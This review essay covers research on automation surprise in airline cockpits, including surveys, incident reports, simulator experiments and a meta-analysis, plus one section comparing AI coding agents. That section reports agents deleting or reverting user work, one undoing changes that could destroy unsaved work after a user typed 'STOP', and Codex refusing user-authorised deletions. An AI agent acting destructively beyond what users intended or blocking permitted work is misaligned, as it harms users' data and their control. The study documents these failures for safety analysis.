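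The conclusion about causes depends mostly on how one interprets "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker took it as a sign of poor understanding, reasoning that aviation equipment is so reliable that the pilot was probably mistaken. That is plausible, but surprises are rare too, and real faults may cause a disproportionate share of them. Nobody checked the equipment, so the survey cannot determine whether they were right. It is much better evidence of how often pilots notice surprises than of what causes them.

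### Asking pilots to explain the automation

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding more directly by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. They analysed 178 questionnaires after discarding 24 that were unclear or incomplete. Every pilot received the takeoff event below and two of the other four.

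| What the aircraft did | Why | All explanations acceptable | At least one acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam aligned with the runway after a sharp turn | It was too fast, too close or at too steep an angle to turn in time | 83% | 91% |
| Kept climbing without levelling off after the pilot selected a new altitude below the aircraft | The autopilot was already capturing the old altitude and ignored the new one | 49% | 58% |
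| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% | 68% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly entered runway | The change had left a gap in the stored route | 29% | 42% |
| Missed altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | The result depended on calculations that the pilot could not see | 21% | 39% |

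Mauro and colleagues give the range of complete and correct answers as 19 to 86 per cent in their summary, but the percentages in their results run from 21 to 83. The figures in the summary match the numbers of pilots, 19 for the descent and 86 for the takeoff.

Pilots did best on the event that resembled a problem in manual flying, where turning too late makes the pilot overshoot the beam. They did worst when the answer depended on the flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates climbs and descents. Mauro and colleagues concluded that understanding declined as the automation became more complex. The results fit that conclusion, but there were only five events, and the researchers ranked complexity by their own judgement.

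Rank and flying hours made no detectable difference to how well pilots explained the events, although captains had averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080. This result and the Dutch finding that less experienced pilots are surprised more often could both be true if experienced pilots learn to recognise and avoid awkward situations without learning why the automation behaves as it does.

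The study partly supports de Boer and Dekker's reading of "system malfunction". If most pilots cannot explain a correctly functioning descent computer, some will probably conclude that it is broken. But the pilots answered on paper, sometimes about equipment unlike their own, and a blank answer counted as wrong. A pilot who cannot explain an event in writing may still handle it well in flight, for example by disconnecting the autopilot.

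### What voluntary reports can and cannot count

NASA runs the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots and others in aviation. In *A Review and Discussion of Flight Management System Incidents*, Eldredge, Mangold and Dodd (1992) used these reports to study errors with flight management systems. They retrieved 282 reports from 1988 and 1989, judged that crew problems with the system had contributed to 129 of the incidents, and analysed 99 of these in detail.

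The largest group of crew errors, with 27 citations, involved mistaken expectations about the system's logic. Choosing the wrong setting on the autopilot panel had 18 citations, and simple keyboard errors had 15. About 72 per cent of the reports concerned climbs, descents or altitude limits at a particular point on the route. One incident could count under several categories.

The reports give details that survey percentages leave out. In one, a controller gave a crew a new heading, altitude and speed at once, and later told them to slow to 170 knots. The crew then found the aircraft was still flying at nearly 250 knots. They began descending while trying to work out why it had not slowed, and the pilot wrote that the lost time "put us behind the aircraft".

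Two harmless steps by another crew caused an unexpected climb, because each pilot changed a setting the other was relying on. The first officer entered 39,000 feet into the flight management computer to check whether the aircraft could climb that high. The aircraft stayed at 35,000 feet because the altitude window on the autopilot panel still limited it. The first officer left 39,000 in the computer, expecting permission to climb. The captain, who also expected permission, then changed the window to 39,000, which removed the limit. The aircraft started climbing and reached about 35,700 feet before the captain stopped it.

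A third report shows how little time there can be to catch an error. A pilot called out that the aircraft was 1,000 feet below its assigned altitude, then looked outside for other traffic. When the pilot looked back, the aircraft was climbing at 4,000 feet per minute with 200 feet to go, and it overshot by 450 feet. At 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft covers 300 feet in 4.5 seconds, compared with 36 seconds at 500 feet per minute. The pilot suggested that the autopilot should slow the climb over the last 1,000 feet, to give the crew time to notice if it failed to level off.

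Eldredge and colleagues found that programming the computer often added work when crews were already busy. Sometimes both pilots became absorbed in programming and nobody watched the flight path. Several reporters resolved to put flying the aircraft ahead of programming the computer. High workload was a factor in 17 citations and insufficient training or proficiency in 12.

These numbers cannot give the rate of surprise in service, because pilots choose whether to report and nobody knows how many similar events they leave out. They may be more likely to report a missed altitude limit, which a controller can see, than a wrong mode that they corrected in time. Eldredge and colleagues also selected reports in which the writer had clearly connected the event with the flight management system, so their sample leaves out events in which the pilot never realised that the system had contributed.

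Local events can also distort the totals. A later working group found that nearly 60 per cent of the voluntary reports it examined from the early 2000s involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. A monthly plot of these reports showed a peak beginning around October 2005. At about that time, Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had introduced new computer-guided departure routes, which they later withdrew to deal with the problems.

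### Comparing accidents with ordinary flights

That working group brought together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, including Woods and Sarter. For the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), its members compared several sources:

- Official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents
- 734 voluntary incident reports
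- Records from 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers aboard
- Interviews with 11 aircraft operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation

Small teams read each accident and incident report and had to agree on how to classify it. The observed flights came from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which an observer sits in the cockpit and records problems and errors, and how the crew deals with them. The audits cover normal work, including errors the crew never discovers.

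The group's figures for mode errors conflict. In the body of the report, it found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26. Its breakdown of the same category in Appendix G identifies only two, or about 8 per cent, and none in the major incidents. The 27 per cent figure is therefore doubtful. Neither figure is a good measure of how often modes confuse crews because, as the group notes, investigators may lack the data to identify such errors.

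A broader category in Appendix G comes closer to automation surprise. It covers automation that behaved in ways the pilots did not intend, expect or understand:

| Factor | Accidents | Major incidents | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaviour unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots' understanding of automation inadequate | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots out of the loop | 54% | 50% | 12% |
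| Pilots overconfident in automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |

The working group warned that these percentages do not show how often each problem occurs in normal flying. It had chosen events that involved control of the flight path, and the major incidents often came to investigators' attention because of an unusual malfunction. Even so, the second row shows that the group found inadequate understanding in about a third of the accidents but in only 5 per cent of the voluntary reports. The events themselves may have differed, but pilots describing their own mistakes may also not know, or not mention, what they failed to understand.

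The observed flights give a better idea of routine mode problems. Observers rated crews' management of automation as poor or marginal in about 10 per cent of takeoffs and climbs and 12 per cent of descents and landings. Mode use contributed to 41 and 45 per cent of those ratings. Multiplying the unrounded shares gives a rough rate:

*takeoff and climb: 9.65% × 41.4% ≈ 4% of flights*

*descent and landing: 11.53% × 45.1% ≈ 5% of flights*

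That is several times the rate of surprises in the Dutch survey, which was about one in 110 flights. The comparison is loose because a crew can use a mode badly without being surprised, and the observers came from different airlines with different standards. But we would expect such a gap if pilots fail to notice, or soon forget, many small problems.

Crews caught and dealt with 52 per cent of automation errors before these led to anything else. Another 37 per cent were associated with a further error or an undesired aircraft state. The remaining 11 per cent apparently did no harm, although crews did not deal with them. Nearly half of the errors occurred during descent, approach and landing, when crews have the least time to correct them.

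The audits also provide some support for the complacency model. Crews often failed to cross-check what they or their colleagues had entered, but this rarely affected the flight path, because the data were usually correct. One operator called the resulting attitude a "lack of suspicion", which is close to the model's "learned carelessness". Cross-checking errors appeared in almost 60 per cent of the accidents, more than twice the rate on observed flights. Part of the difference may arise because investigators look harder for missed checks after a crash.

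The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from confusion. Crews who avoided it anticipated what a mode would do next, using more knowledge and more thorough briefings than their airlines required. This fits the sensemaking model better, because the pilots were forming expectations, not just checking the display more often. The audits therefore support parts of both models, whereas de Boer and Dekker's survey appeared to favour only one.

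Observers also recorded an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights. Some were minor defects the airline already knew about, and many probably had nothing to do with automation. Still, this rate weakens the argument that the Dutch pilots who blamed a malfunction were usually mistaken.

### Surprises with AI coding agents

Software developers now report similar problems with AI coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands for a user. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined public bug reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked the 1,161 reports returned by a broad search by signs of a serious action, a stated expectation and an attempt to regain control. Yan assessed 106 reports, including 16 from an earlier search, and reconstructed 30 episodes.

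For each episode, Yan recorded what the person had relied on, what the software enforced, when the person noticed the problem, and whether stepping in helped. Yan was the only coder, used an AI assistant to suggest codes, and did not do a planned consistency check. About 510 reports that the script had ranked highly remained unread. The counts therefore describe only these 30 episodes and do not show how often the products fail.

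In 17 episodes, a control worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered. One developer had written safety rules for part of a project that loaded only when the agent opened files with a particular tool, but the agent edited the files another way. The developer noticed days later, after a corrupted file had spread to the backups. In five episodes, people treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it, and in another five they did not know that the agent or tool had a particular capability. In only three episodes did a control fail even though the person understood it correctly.

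Nobody noticed the problem before the agent acted. People noticed during the action in nine episodes, afterwards but before further effects in five, and only after damage in 16. The lack of earlier detection is less striking because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, which would usually exclude cases where a developer saw a dangerous command coming and stopped it. The Dutch survey has the opposite gap, since it leaves out surprises that pilots never noticed.

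Human intervention fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, people did not try to intervene or the outcome was unclear. When one user typed "STOP" during unwanted edits, the agent stopped editing but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

These episodes fit the definition of automation surprise, and some closely resemble mode problems in a cockpit. A "demo mode" for screen sharing silently switched off one developer's safety checks for three days, while the tool's diagnostic display showed no problem. In other cases, Codex refused deletions that the user had authorised, because a hidden setting overrode the visible one.

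An autopilot, however, follows fixed rules, so a pilot who knows the rules and the current state can usually predict what it will do. Even an expert cannot be certain what a coding agent will do, because it may not follow a written instruction. One of Yan's episodes also began without a surprised person. A tool had added a misleading note to its output, and another AI agent mistook the note for an attack.

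A pilot may have seconds to correct a wrong mode before the aircraft leaves its altitude, whereas a coding agent can delete a folder before its user has any chance to react. The user may then have hours to investigate. Much of the work in Yan's episodes was finding out afterwards what the agent had changed and which saved version was correct. Yan did not measure workload or the time available to respond, so the episodes are evidence of surprise but not of overload.

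## Simulator studies with professional pilots

A simulator lets researchers give every pilot the same problem at the same moment and watch the response, so they do not have to rely on what pilots noticed, remembered or chose to report. Researchers have used simulators to find gaps in what pilots know about their automation, to record where pilots look, to measure how much worse pilots perform when an emergency comes without warning, and to test training meant to help.

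### Stopping a takeoff at 40 knots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 for about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown airliners with computerised cockpits for an average of about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Sarter and Woods built the flight around examples of trouble with the flight management system that they had gathered from a survey and from watching pilots train, so that every pilot faced situations that may come up only rarely in service. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller.

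Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. The right answer depends on how the automatic throttle behaves as the aircraft gathers speed:

1. The pilot moves the throttle levers part of the way forward and presses a button that hands them over to the automatic throttle.
2. The automatic throttle pushes the levers to the takeoff setting. Below 64 knots, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back.
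3. At 64 knots, it switches to a "throttle hold" mode by itself. The levers then stay where they are, and the pilot can move them by hand.

Pulling the levers back therefore has different results above and below 64 knots. At 80 knots it gives idle thrust, but at 40 knots the engines may return to takeoff power during braking if the pilot lets go of the levers. At the lower speed, the pilot also has to disconnect the automatic throttle.

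Sixteen of the 20 pilots described closing the throttles, selecting reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. When the researchers asked about it, three of the 16 realised what they had left out. Another two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Four pilots gave the right answer at once, although one of them thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 pilots did not understand how the automatic throttle works during takeoff, and that three understood it but failed to apply what they knew.

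The pilots only described this procedure, so the result shows what they knew, not necessarily what they would have done. A pilot might keep a hand on the levers out of habit, but Sarter and Woods doubted that this would save someone who had no reason to expect the levers to move. The risky period, from 40 to 64 knots, is also short. It lasts only six seconds if the aircraft gains about 4 knots per second, a plausible figure for an airliner. Most pilots will never have to stop a takeoff in those seconds, which helps explain how they can fly for years without discovering the gap in their knowledge.

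### Good at routine, unaware of the gaps

The same pilots did well at ordinary tasks. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with changing a route, entering a holding pattern or setting up an instrument approach. They did much worse when a question required them to predict the automation's behaviour or to deal with something unusual:

| What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|
| How to stop a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 disconnected the automatic throttle |
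| Which two main throttle modes the display would show during takeoff | 5 of 20 named both |
| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| How the computer controls speed in two kinds of programmed descent | 9 of 20 knew for one kind, 8 of 20 for the other |
| How to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

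In the last case, another seven pilots suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not. A pilot who has to turn away quickly from another aircraft may not have time to find out which method works.

Eight of the 20 pilots also experienced an automation surprise during the flight. On this aircraft, the approach mode starts a descent only if the pilot has first selected a lower altitude on the autopilot panel. These pilots engaged the mode without doing so, and the aircraft stayed level.

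Sarter and Woods also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, when the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, but an aircraft descending from 3,000 feet at a typical 700 feet per minute reaches the ground in little more than four minutes, so a delay of several minutes would use up most of the approach. Similarly, the only sign of trouble in Rushby's MD-88 example was that a few letters had vanished.

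The experiment showed gaps in knowledge and attention among pilots who were neither rushed nor overloaded. The researchers told the pilots not to hurry when using the computer or the autopilot panel, and asked their questions during quiet parts of the flight. Sarter and Woods inferred that the gaps would do the most harm in unusual situations with little time. They did not test this, but it seems likely, since a pilot who cannot recall a procedure at leisure would hardly do better in a rush.

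Many of the pilots had not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods call this miscalibration, and suggest that pilots can avoid the parts of the system they understand poorly by sticking to a few familiar methods. This is another reason to be cautious about the causes the Dutch pilots gave for their surprises, because people cannot report a gap they have never noticed. When Mauro and colleagues later asked pilots to explain surprising events on paper, the pilots' understanding was similarly uneven.

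Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experienced pilots also matched their methods to the time available. Shortly after takeoff, when the task was to fly outbound along a bearing from a radio beacon, 13 of the 14 used a simple setting on the autopilot panel, which required less typing and less time looking down than programming the computer. At 29,000 feet, where they felt they had time, 11 of the 14 chose to program a descent.

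Sarter and Woods concluded that trainees, by contrast, tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but their own figures show no consistent preference for more automation. Five of the six trainees programmed the computer for the task after takeoff, but all six chose the simpler panel mode for a climb at low altitude, and five chose it for the descent from 29,000 feet. The trainees do seem to have been less sensitive to time pressure.

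### Looking at a display without understanding it

In a later study, published in 2000, Sarter and Woods simulated complete flights in the Airbus A320 and found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in this more advanced aircraft. The A320's automation does more on its own, and its functions depend more on one another. Sarter and Woods thought this might explain why pilots had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want.

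An experiment that records only whether pilots notice a change can't show whether they looked at the display. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described a study that used eye tracking to find out. Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois ran the study, and Sarter was one of the researchers. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator that did not move. A camera system recorded where they looked, and afterwards they took a test of how well they understood the automation.

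The researchers changed the runway before departure, altered altitude limits, and sent the aircraft off its programmed course so that the pilot had to rejoin the route. They also falsified the mode annunciator three times, twice for the mode that controls climb and descent and once for the automatic throttle. A false annunciation is a demanding test because the aircraft keeps flying correctly, so the pilot has no other clue. Missing one would have been harmless on that flight, but a pilot who does not notice a false mode would probably also miss a real but unwanted one until the aircraft did something odd.

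The team's results, published in 2007, showed that pilots checked basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the automation's settings. They often did not verify that a mode they had selected was active, and they missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases, they looked at the annunciation but did not think about it deeply enough to understand what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed the problems partly to displays that make the automation's state hard to see and partly to gaps in pilots' knowledge of complex modes.

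A more noticeable display may help a pilot who never looked at the mode annunciator, but a pilot who looked and did not understand it has to know what the mode will do next. Mumaw reported that training for pilots moving to computerised airliners covered only the basics of operating the automation, and left them to learn on the job why it behaved as it did and when to use each mode. They often could not, because the aircraft gave them too little feedback and nobody was there to teach them.

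*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it, and that an operator may be aware of information without having looked directly at it. Researchers can better judge what a pilot understood if they also use the pilot's own account or control inputs.

### Monitoring by the other pilot

Airline crews divide their work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, who is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, observed that most research on monitoring had studied the pilot flying, although monitoring involves both pilots.

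Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues tested 19 first officers in the monitoring role in a Boeing 737-700 simulator (*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*). The captain was secretly working for the researchers and made scripted mistakes. On one approach, for example, the captain asked for a flap setting at around 190 knots, about 20 knots too fast for it. A good monitor would object or wait before moving the lever. On another flight, the controller offered a shortcut that left too few miles to slow down and descend to the altitude required at the next point on the route.

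Pilots who handled these problems well seemed to shift their attention to the display with the relevant information. They looked more at the main flight display when speed was the issue, and more at the navigation display when the problem was meeting an altitude limit further along the route. Pilots who missed the problems divided their attention between the two displays in much the same way each time. Zaal and colleagues suggest that good monitoring means deliberately looking for the information each problem requires rather than following a fixed scanning pattern. This fits the sensemaking model, in which expectations guide where people look.

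The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because few pilots failed some of the tests and the researchers did no statistical analysis of this part of their data. The way they measured attention also affected the result. In the flap test, they measured it from the captain's request until the first officer moved the lever. A pilot who obeyed at once had little time to look anywhere, and reaching for the lever would have taken up some of that time. Spending less time looking at the speed display could therefore be a result of obeying immediately as well as a reason for it.

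The participating airline had expected the flight director's steering bars to draw too much of the monitoring pilot's attention during the final approach. Zaal and colleagues found no evidence for this. Pilots looked at the main display for an average of 41 per cent of the time with the bars on and 49 per cent with them off. This difference was the opposite of what the airline expected, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The experienced instructors who had proposed the idea were probably wrong about where pilots look.

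### Noticing trouble without finding the cause

In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) studied how airline pilots dealt with disturbances to their flight path during a simulated flight with several automation problems. The pilots completed the flight successfully but varied considerably in how they coped. Poor feedback delayed detection, which allowed the disturbances to become more serious. The pilots seldom tried to diagnose what had gone wrong, partly because they did not know enough about the automation and partly because they had no time.

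Skipping the diagnosis saves time but leaves the cause in place, so the same problem may return. The pilot may also learn nothing from the event and begin the next flight with the same gap in knowledge that caused the surprise.

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, found a similar weakness in a later study of 16 pilots in a 747-400 simulator. The pilots' manual flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised, although Bainbridge had warned that manual skills fade without use. The pilots had more trouble thinking through a problem. Casner told Inside Science that when simple instruments such as the altimeter failed, the pilots generally knew something was wrong, but their troubleshooting "was not so good". He added that training does not really teach pilots how to plan an investigation. If so, extra practice at flying by hand would address the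 skill that had held up better.

### Surprise and startle in experiments

The studies so far concern what pilots know and notice, but accident investigators have also blamed the shock of the event itself. In *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, Landman (2019) built a model to separate the possible causes of poor performance. It starts from the idea of a frame, as Rankin and colleagues did, and treats startle and surprise as separate causes.

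In the model, a startle raises stress and draws attention to the threat. A surprised pilot has to adjust or replace the frame, which takes slow, deliberate thought. Stress interferes with this because it reduces working memory and makes it harder to move attention between tasks. A startled pilot whose frame still fits may therefore recover quickly, but a stressed pilot working from the wrong frame is much worse off.

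Researchers can cause startle with a sudden loud noise, but to cause surprise they have to lead the pilot to expect something else, and the event itself can be quite subtle. Landman describes an experiment by Martin and colleagues in which pilots broke off a landing twice, once normally and once with a fire alarm and a loud explosion. The noise did not require a change of plan, but a third of the pilots started the manoeuvre late. Their reaction was probably not pure startle, because the explosion was also unexpected.

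To study surprise, Schroeder and colleagues misled pilots about what was coming and then used a sudden tailwind to stall the simulated aircraft on its final approach. Seventy-eight per cent of the pilots made errors in the recovery procedure, although they had used it many times shortly before. But the researchers did not also test these pilots on an expected stall, so some of them might have made errors even without the surprise.

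Landman and colleagues compared how pilots handled the same stall with and without a warning. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from eight unusual situations, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced both versions of the test stall, and half faced the unannounced one first. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while, without the pilots' knowledge, the simulator adjusted the aircraft's trim to raise the nose.

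To make the stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the second part of the session would be about spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. They asked the pilots to start a climb over a landmark and pay attention to how it felt. They also had the pilots rate how sick they felt, on a scale placed beside the throttles, about five seconds before the landmark, as the stall began. In the other condition, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would happen at the landmark.

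The share of pilots who followed the recovery procedure was around 25 per cent lower when the stall came as a surprise. Pilots' ratings and physiological measurements confirmed that they were more surprised and startled. The result is striking because the pilots had practised the recovery only minutes earlier, whereas a crew in service may not have done so for months.

The comparison also showed an error that surprise does not explain. The procedure requires pilots to lower the nose before rolling the wings level, because the wings cannot work properly until they meet the air at a shallower angle. All 20 pilots levelled the wings first, even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman saw this as an intuitive response that is hard to suppress.

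The sickness scale kept the stall unexpected, but it also made the pilots look away from their instruments as the stall began, which may explain some of the difference. The distraction matters more for how quickly they reacted than for the order in which they carried out the steps. The pilots also flew alone, without a colleague who might have noticed the falling speed.

Landman and colleagues then tested whether an incorrect expectation can cause errors without much stress. In a simulator and in a real aircraft, they misled people about which way the aircraft was banking and asked them to level the wings. Some misread the artificial horizon, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, and steered the wrong way. They steered too quickly for overload to have caused the error. The mistake resembles one in the Flash Airlines accident of 2004, in which the captain believed the aircraft was turning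 left. When the first officer said it was turning right, the captain asked, "How turning right?" and then steered further right. Investigators disagreed about the cause of that crash, but the experiments show that people can make this kind of error.

### Practising emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Airline pilots often train on the same emergencies in the same order, so they know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on several emergencies, presented first as they are in training and then in unfamiliar ways. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to the familiar versions. With the unfamiliar versions, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

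The pilots clearly knew the correct responses, so their difficulty was in recognising when to use them. Geven said that trainers overlook recognition as a skill people have to learn. However, the unfamiliar versions may have been harder as well as less expected, because a sign in an unusual place is harder to interpret. Landman also notes that the researchers did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's stall experiment deals with both objections, because it used the same stall each time and measured surprise.

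Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable practice would help, using two groups of ten airline pilots in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Both groups flew 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures. One group faced the failures in a mixed order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft that failed, and knew only that something would go wrong. The other group repeated the same failures in blocks and knew beforehand what would happen and how to respond.

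In the final test, the right engine slowly lost more than half its power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Unequal thrust pushes the aircraft's nose to one side, and the pilot normally uses the rudder to hold it straight. With one engine, the controls are too weak to do this below about 80 knots, only 5 knots under the normal approach speed. A pilot could stay in control by keeping the speed up, descending more steeply with little power, or reducing the good engine's thrust to match the bad one's. Neither group had practised such a landing.

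Pilots in the varied group were more likely to land successfully and to apply what they had practised, although they had been slower to identify failures during training. An instructor who judged the two methods by performance during training could therefore have preferred the one that prepared pilots less well.

The varied training apparently made particular skills easier to transfer, but there is no sign that it made pilots better at dealing with surprise in general. The groups did not differ significantly in a separate test in which the airspeed indicator gave a false reading, a problem unrelated to the failures the pilots had practised. The tests directly followed the practice, so they do not show how long the benefit would last. The researchers also moved three pilots between the groups to balance their experience, so the allocation was not fully random.

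### Methods for managing startle

Some trainers have looked for a method that pilots could use in any emergency, including one they have never practised. Landman and colleagues tested a four-step checklist in which the pilot takes a moment to relax, calls out basic information such as speed and altitude, outlines the problem, and makes a plan. Twelve pilots learned the checklist, 12 had training without it, and all 24 then flew four surprising scenarios.

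Pilots with the checklist planned ahead better and made more decisions before events forced them to. But their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early, when they should have been flying the aircraft. This trade-off depends on how much time the crew has, because a checklist takes time at the start in the hope of a quicker or better diagnosis later. The Qantas 32 crew had almost an hour, which was easily enough time to use one. On Air France 447, the aircraft began to climb steeply within seconds, so pausing before controlling the flight path could have made things worse.

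In one airline's simpler method, a pilot who felt overwhelmed would slowly turn their head from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. This was meant to prevent a hasty reaction, give the pilot an overview, and lead to a check with the other pilot. Landman and colleagues evaluated the method with two-pilot crews during regular training, so the participants were more typical of airline pilots than volunteers are. Very few used it in the emergency that followed, and most of those asked did not think highly of it.

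Hardly anyone tried the movement, so this failure does not show that the movement itself is useless. The airline's pilots had also received less explanation and practice than those who learned the checklist. But a method for managing surprise only helps if surprised pilots remember to use it, and these pilots mostly did not.

More recent results, including those of Mohrmann and Field's sensemaking training, are also modest. Zaal and colleagues gave their first officers an hour of monitoring training halfway through the experiment, and an initial analysis found no difference in where they looked before and after it. The training was not intended to change where they looked, so this result is weak evidence about its value. Varied practice has the best support so far of the methods tested, although mainly from one trial with 20 pilots.

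### Danger, boredom and small numbers

Simulators let researchers repeat an emergency exactly, which no airline could do safely in flight. They can also cause measurable startle and surprise, as the ratings in Landman's experiments show. But pilots in a simulator know they are not in physical danger, and they usually expect something to go wrong. Landman's team needed an elaborate false story to make one stall unexpected. The team's 20 volunteers also scored lower than average on an anxiety questionnaire, so stress could have a larger effect on other pilots.

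Most experiments also leave out boredom. A pilot on a long flight may watch a working autopilot for hours before anything happens, and according to the complacency model, this is when pilots check it less. In their 737-300 experiment, Sarter and Woods sped up the simulated aircraft during the quiet parts of the flight to save time. Their pilots met one problem after another in an hour, which would tend to keep them alert. Pilots could well perform worse after several uneventful hours.

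Simulators also have technical limits. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, Advani said that training simulators usually treat automation as either on or off, because nobody has programmed the slight faults and deviations that might mislead a crew. Stalls have been hard to reproduce because few people have deliberately stalled an airliner, so data are scarce. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* compared three new ways of simulating a stall in a Boeing 737-800. One matched data from flight tests, another combined calculations and wind tunnel results with a test pilot's opinion, and the third only added a tendency to roll to the existing simulation.

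Finally, the groups are small. Hansman told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for Casner's later study, because realistic simulator studies are very expensive and difficult to run. A small group is enough to reveal a common problem. If 16 of 20 pilots leave out a step, the true proportion among similar pilots is very unlikely to be below half. A small group is much less useful for comparing two kinds of training. Suppose that eight of ten pilots land safely after one course and three of ten after another. If the courses were equally good, a difference at least this large would still have a seven per cent probability under Fisher's exact test, which is above the usual five per cent limit for statistical significance.

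Small groups are weakest as evidence that something is safe. All 18 of Casner's pilots handled the familiar emergencies correctly. The highest failure rate *p* that would still give 18 successes in a row five per cent of the time follows from:

*(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.15*

A perfect score from 18 pilots is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven.

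## Controlled experiments on the degree of automation and on taking back control

Simulator studies with airline pilots use small groups and usually keep the existing automation unchanged. In a laboratory, researchers can automate more of a task for some people than for others, make the automation fail, and measure how well each person copes. This lets them test Bainbridge's argument that taking over becomes harder when the machine has been doing most of the work.

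### Choosing a route after the program fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, asked volunteers to solve car navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They compared five arrangements:

- The person decided without help.
- The program made a recommendation and the person decided.
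- The program acted if the person agreed.
- The program acted unless the person objected.
- The program acted alone.

When the expert system failed, the volunteers had to make the decisions themselves. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide, and the delay was worse after full automation than after intermediate levels of automation. People using the automation still perceived the basic facts but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route do not have to consider why it is a good one, as they would if they worked it out themselves.

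The volunteers lost awareness, but their workload did not differ reliably between the arrangements. The automation used up more of the time margin by lengthening diagnosis, the step that a wrong frame also delays.

The effects of automation also depend on which part of the task the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Their 30 participants benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it was working. After a failure, participants who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose the option, so adding automation did not always reduce awareness.

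### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) included both experiments in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from separate studies. They compared systems by their degree of automation, which depends on which stages of a task are automated and how much authority the machine has. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The machine has more authority if it acts unless someone objects than if it only makes a suggestion.

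Onnasch and colleagues expected more automation to improve routine work but make a failure harder to handle. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther. The 18 experiments had measured performance in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall pattern.

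| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the expected direction, but the evidence for lower workload is weak. The published test statistic for workload, −1.284 from 12 experiments, gives a one-tailed probability of about 0.11, not the printed 0.056. The evidence for the other three results is stronger, although the awareness result is close to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

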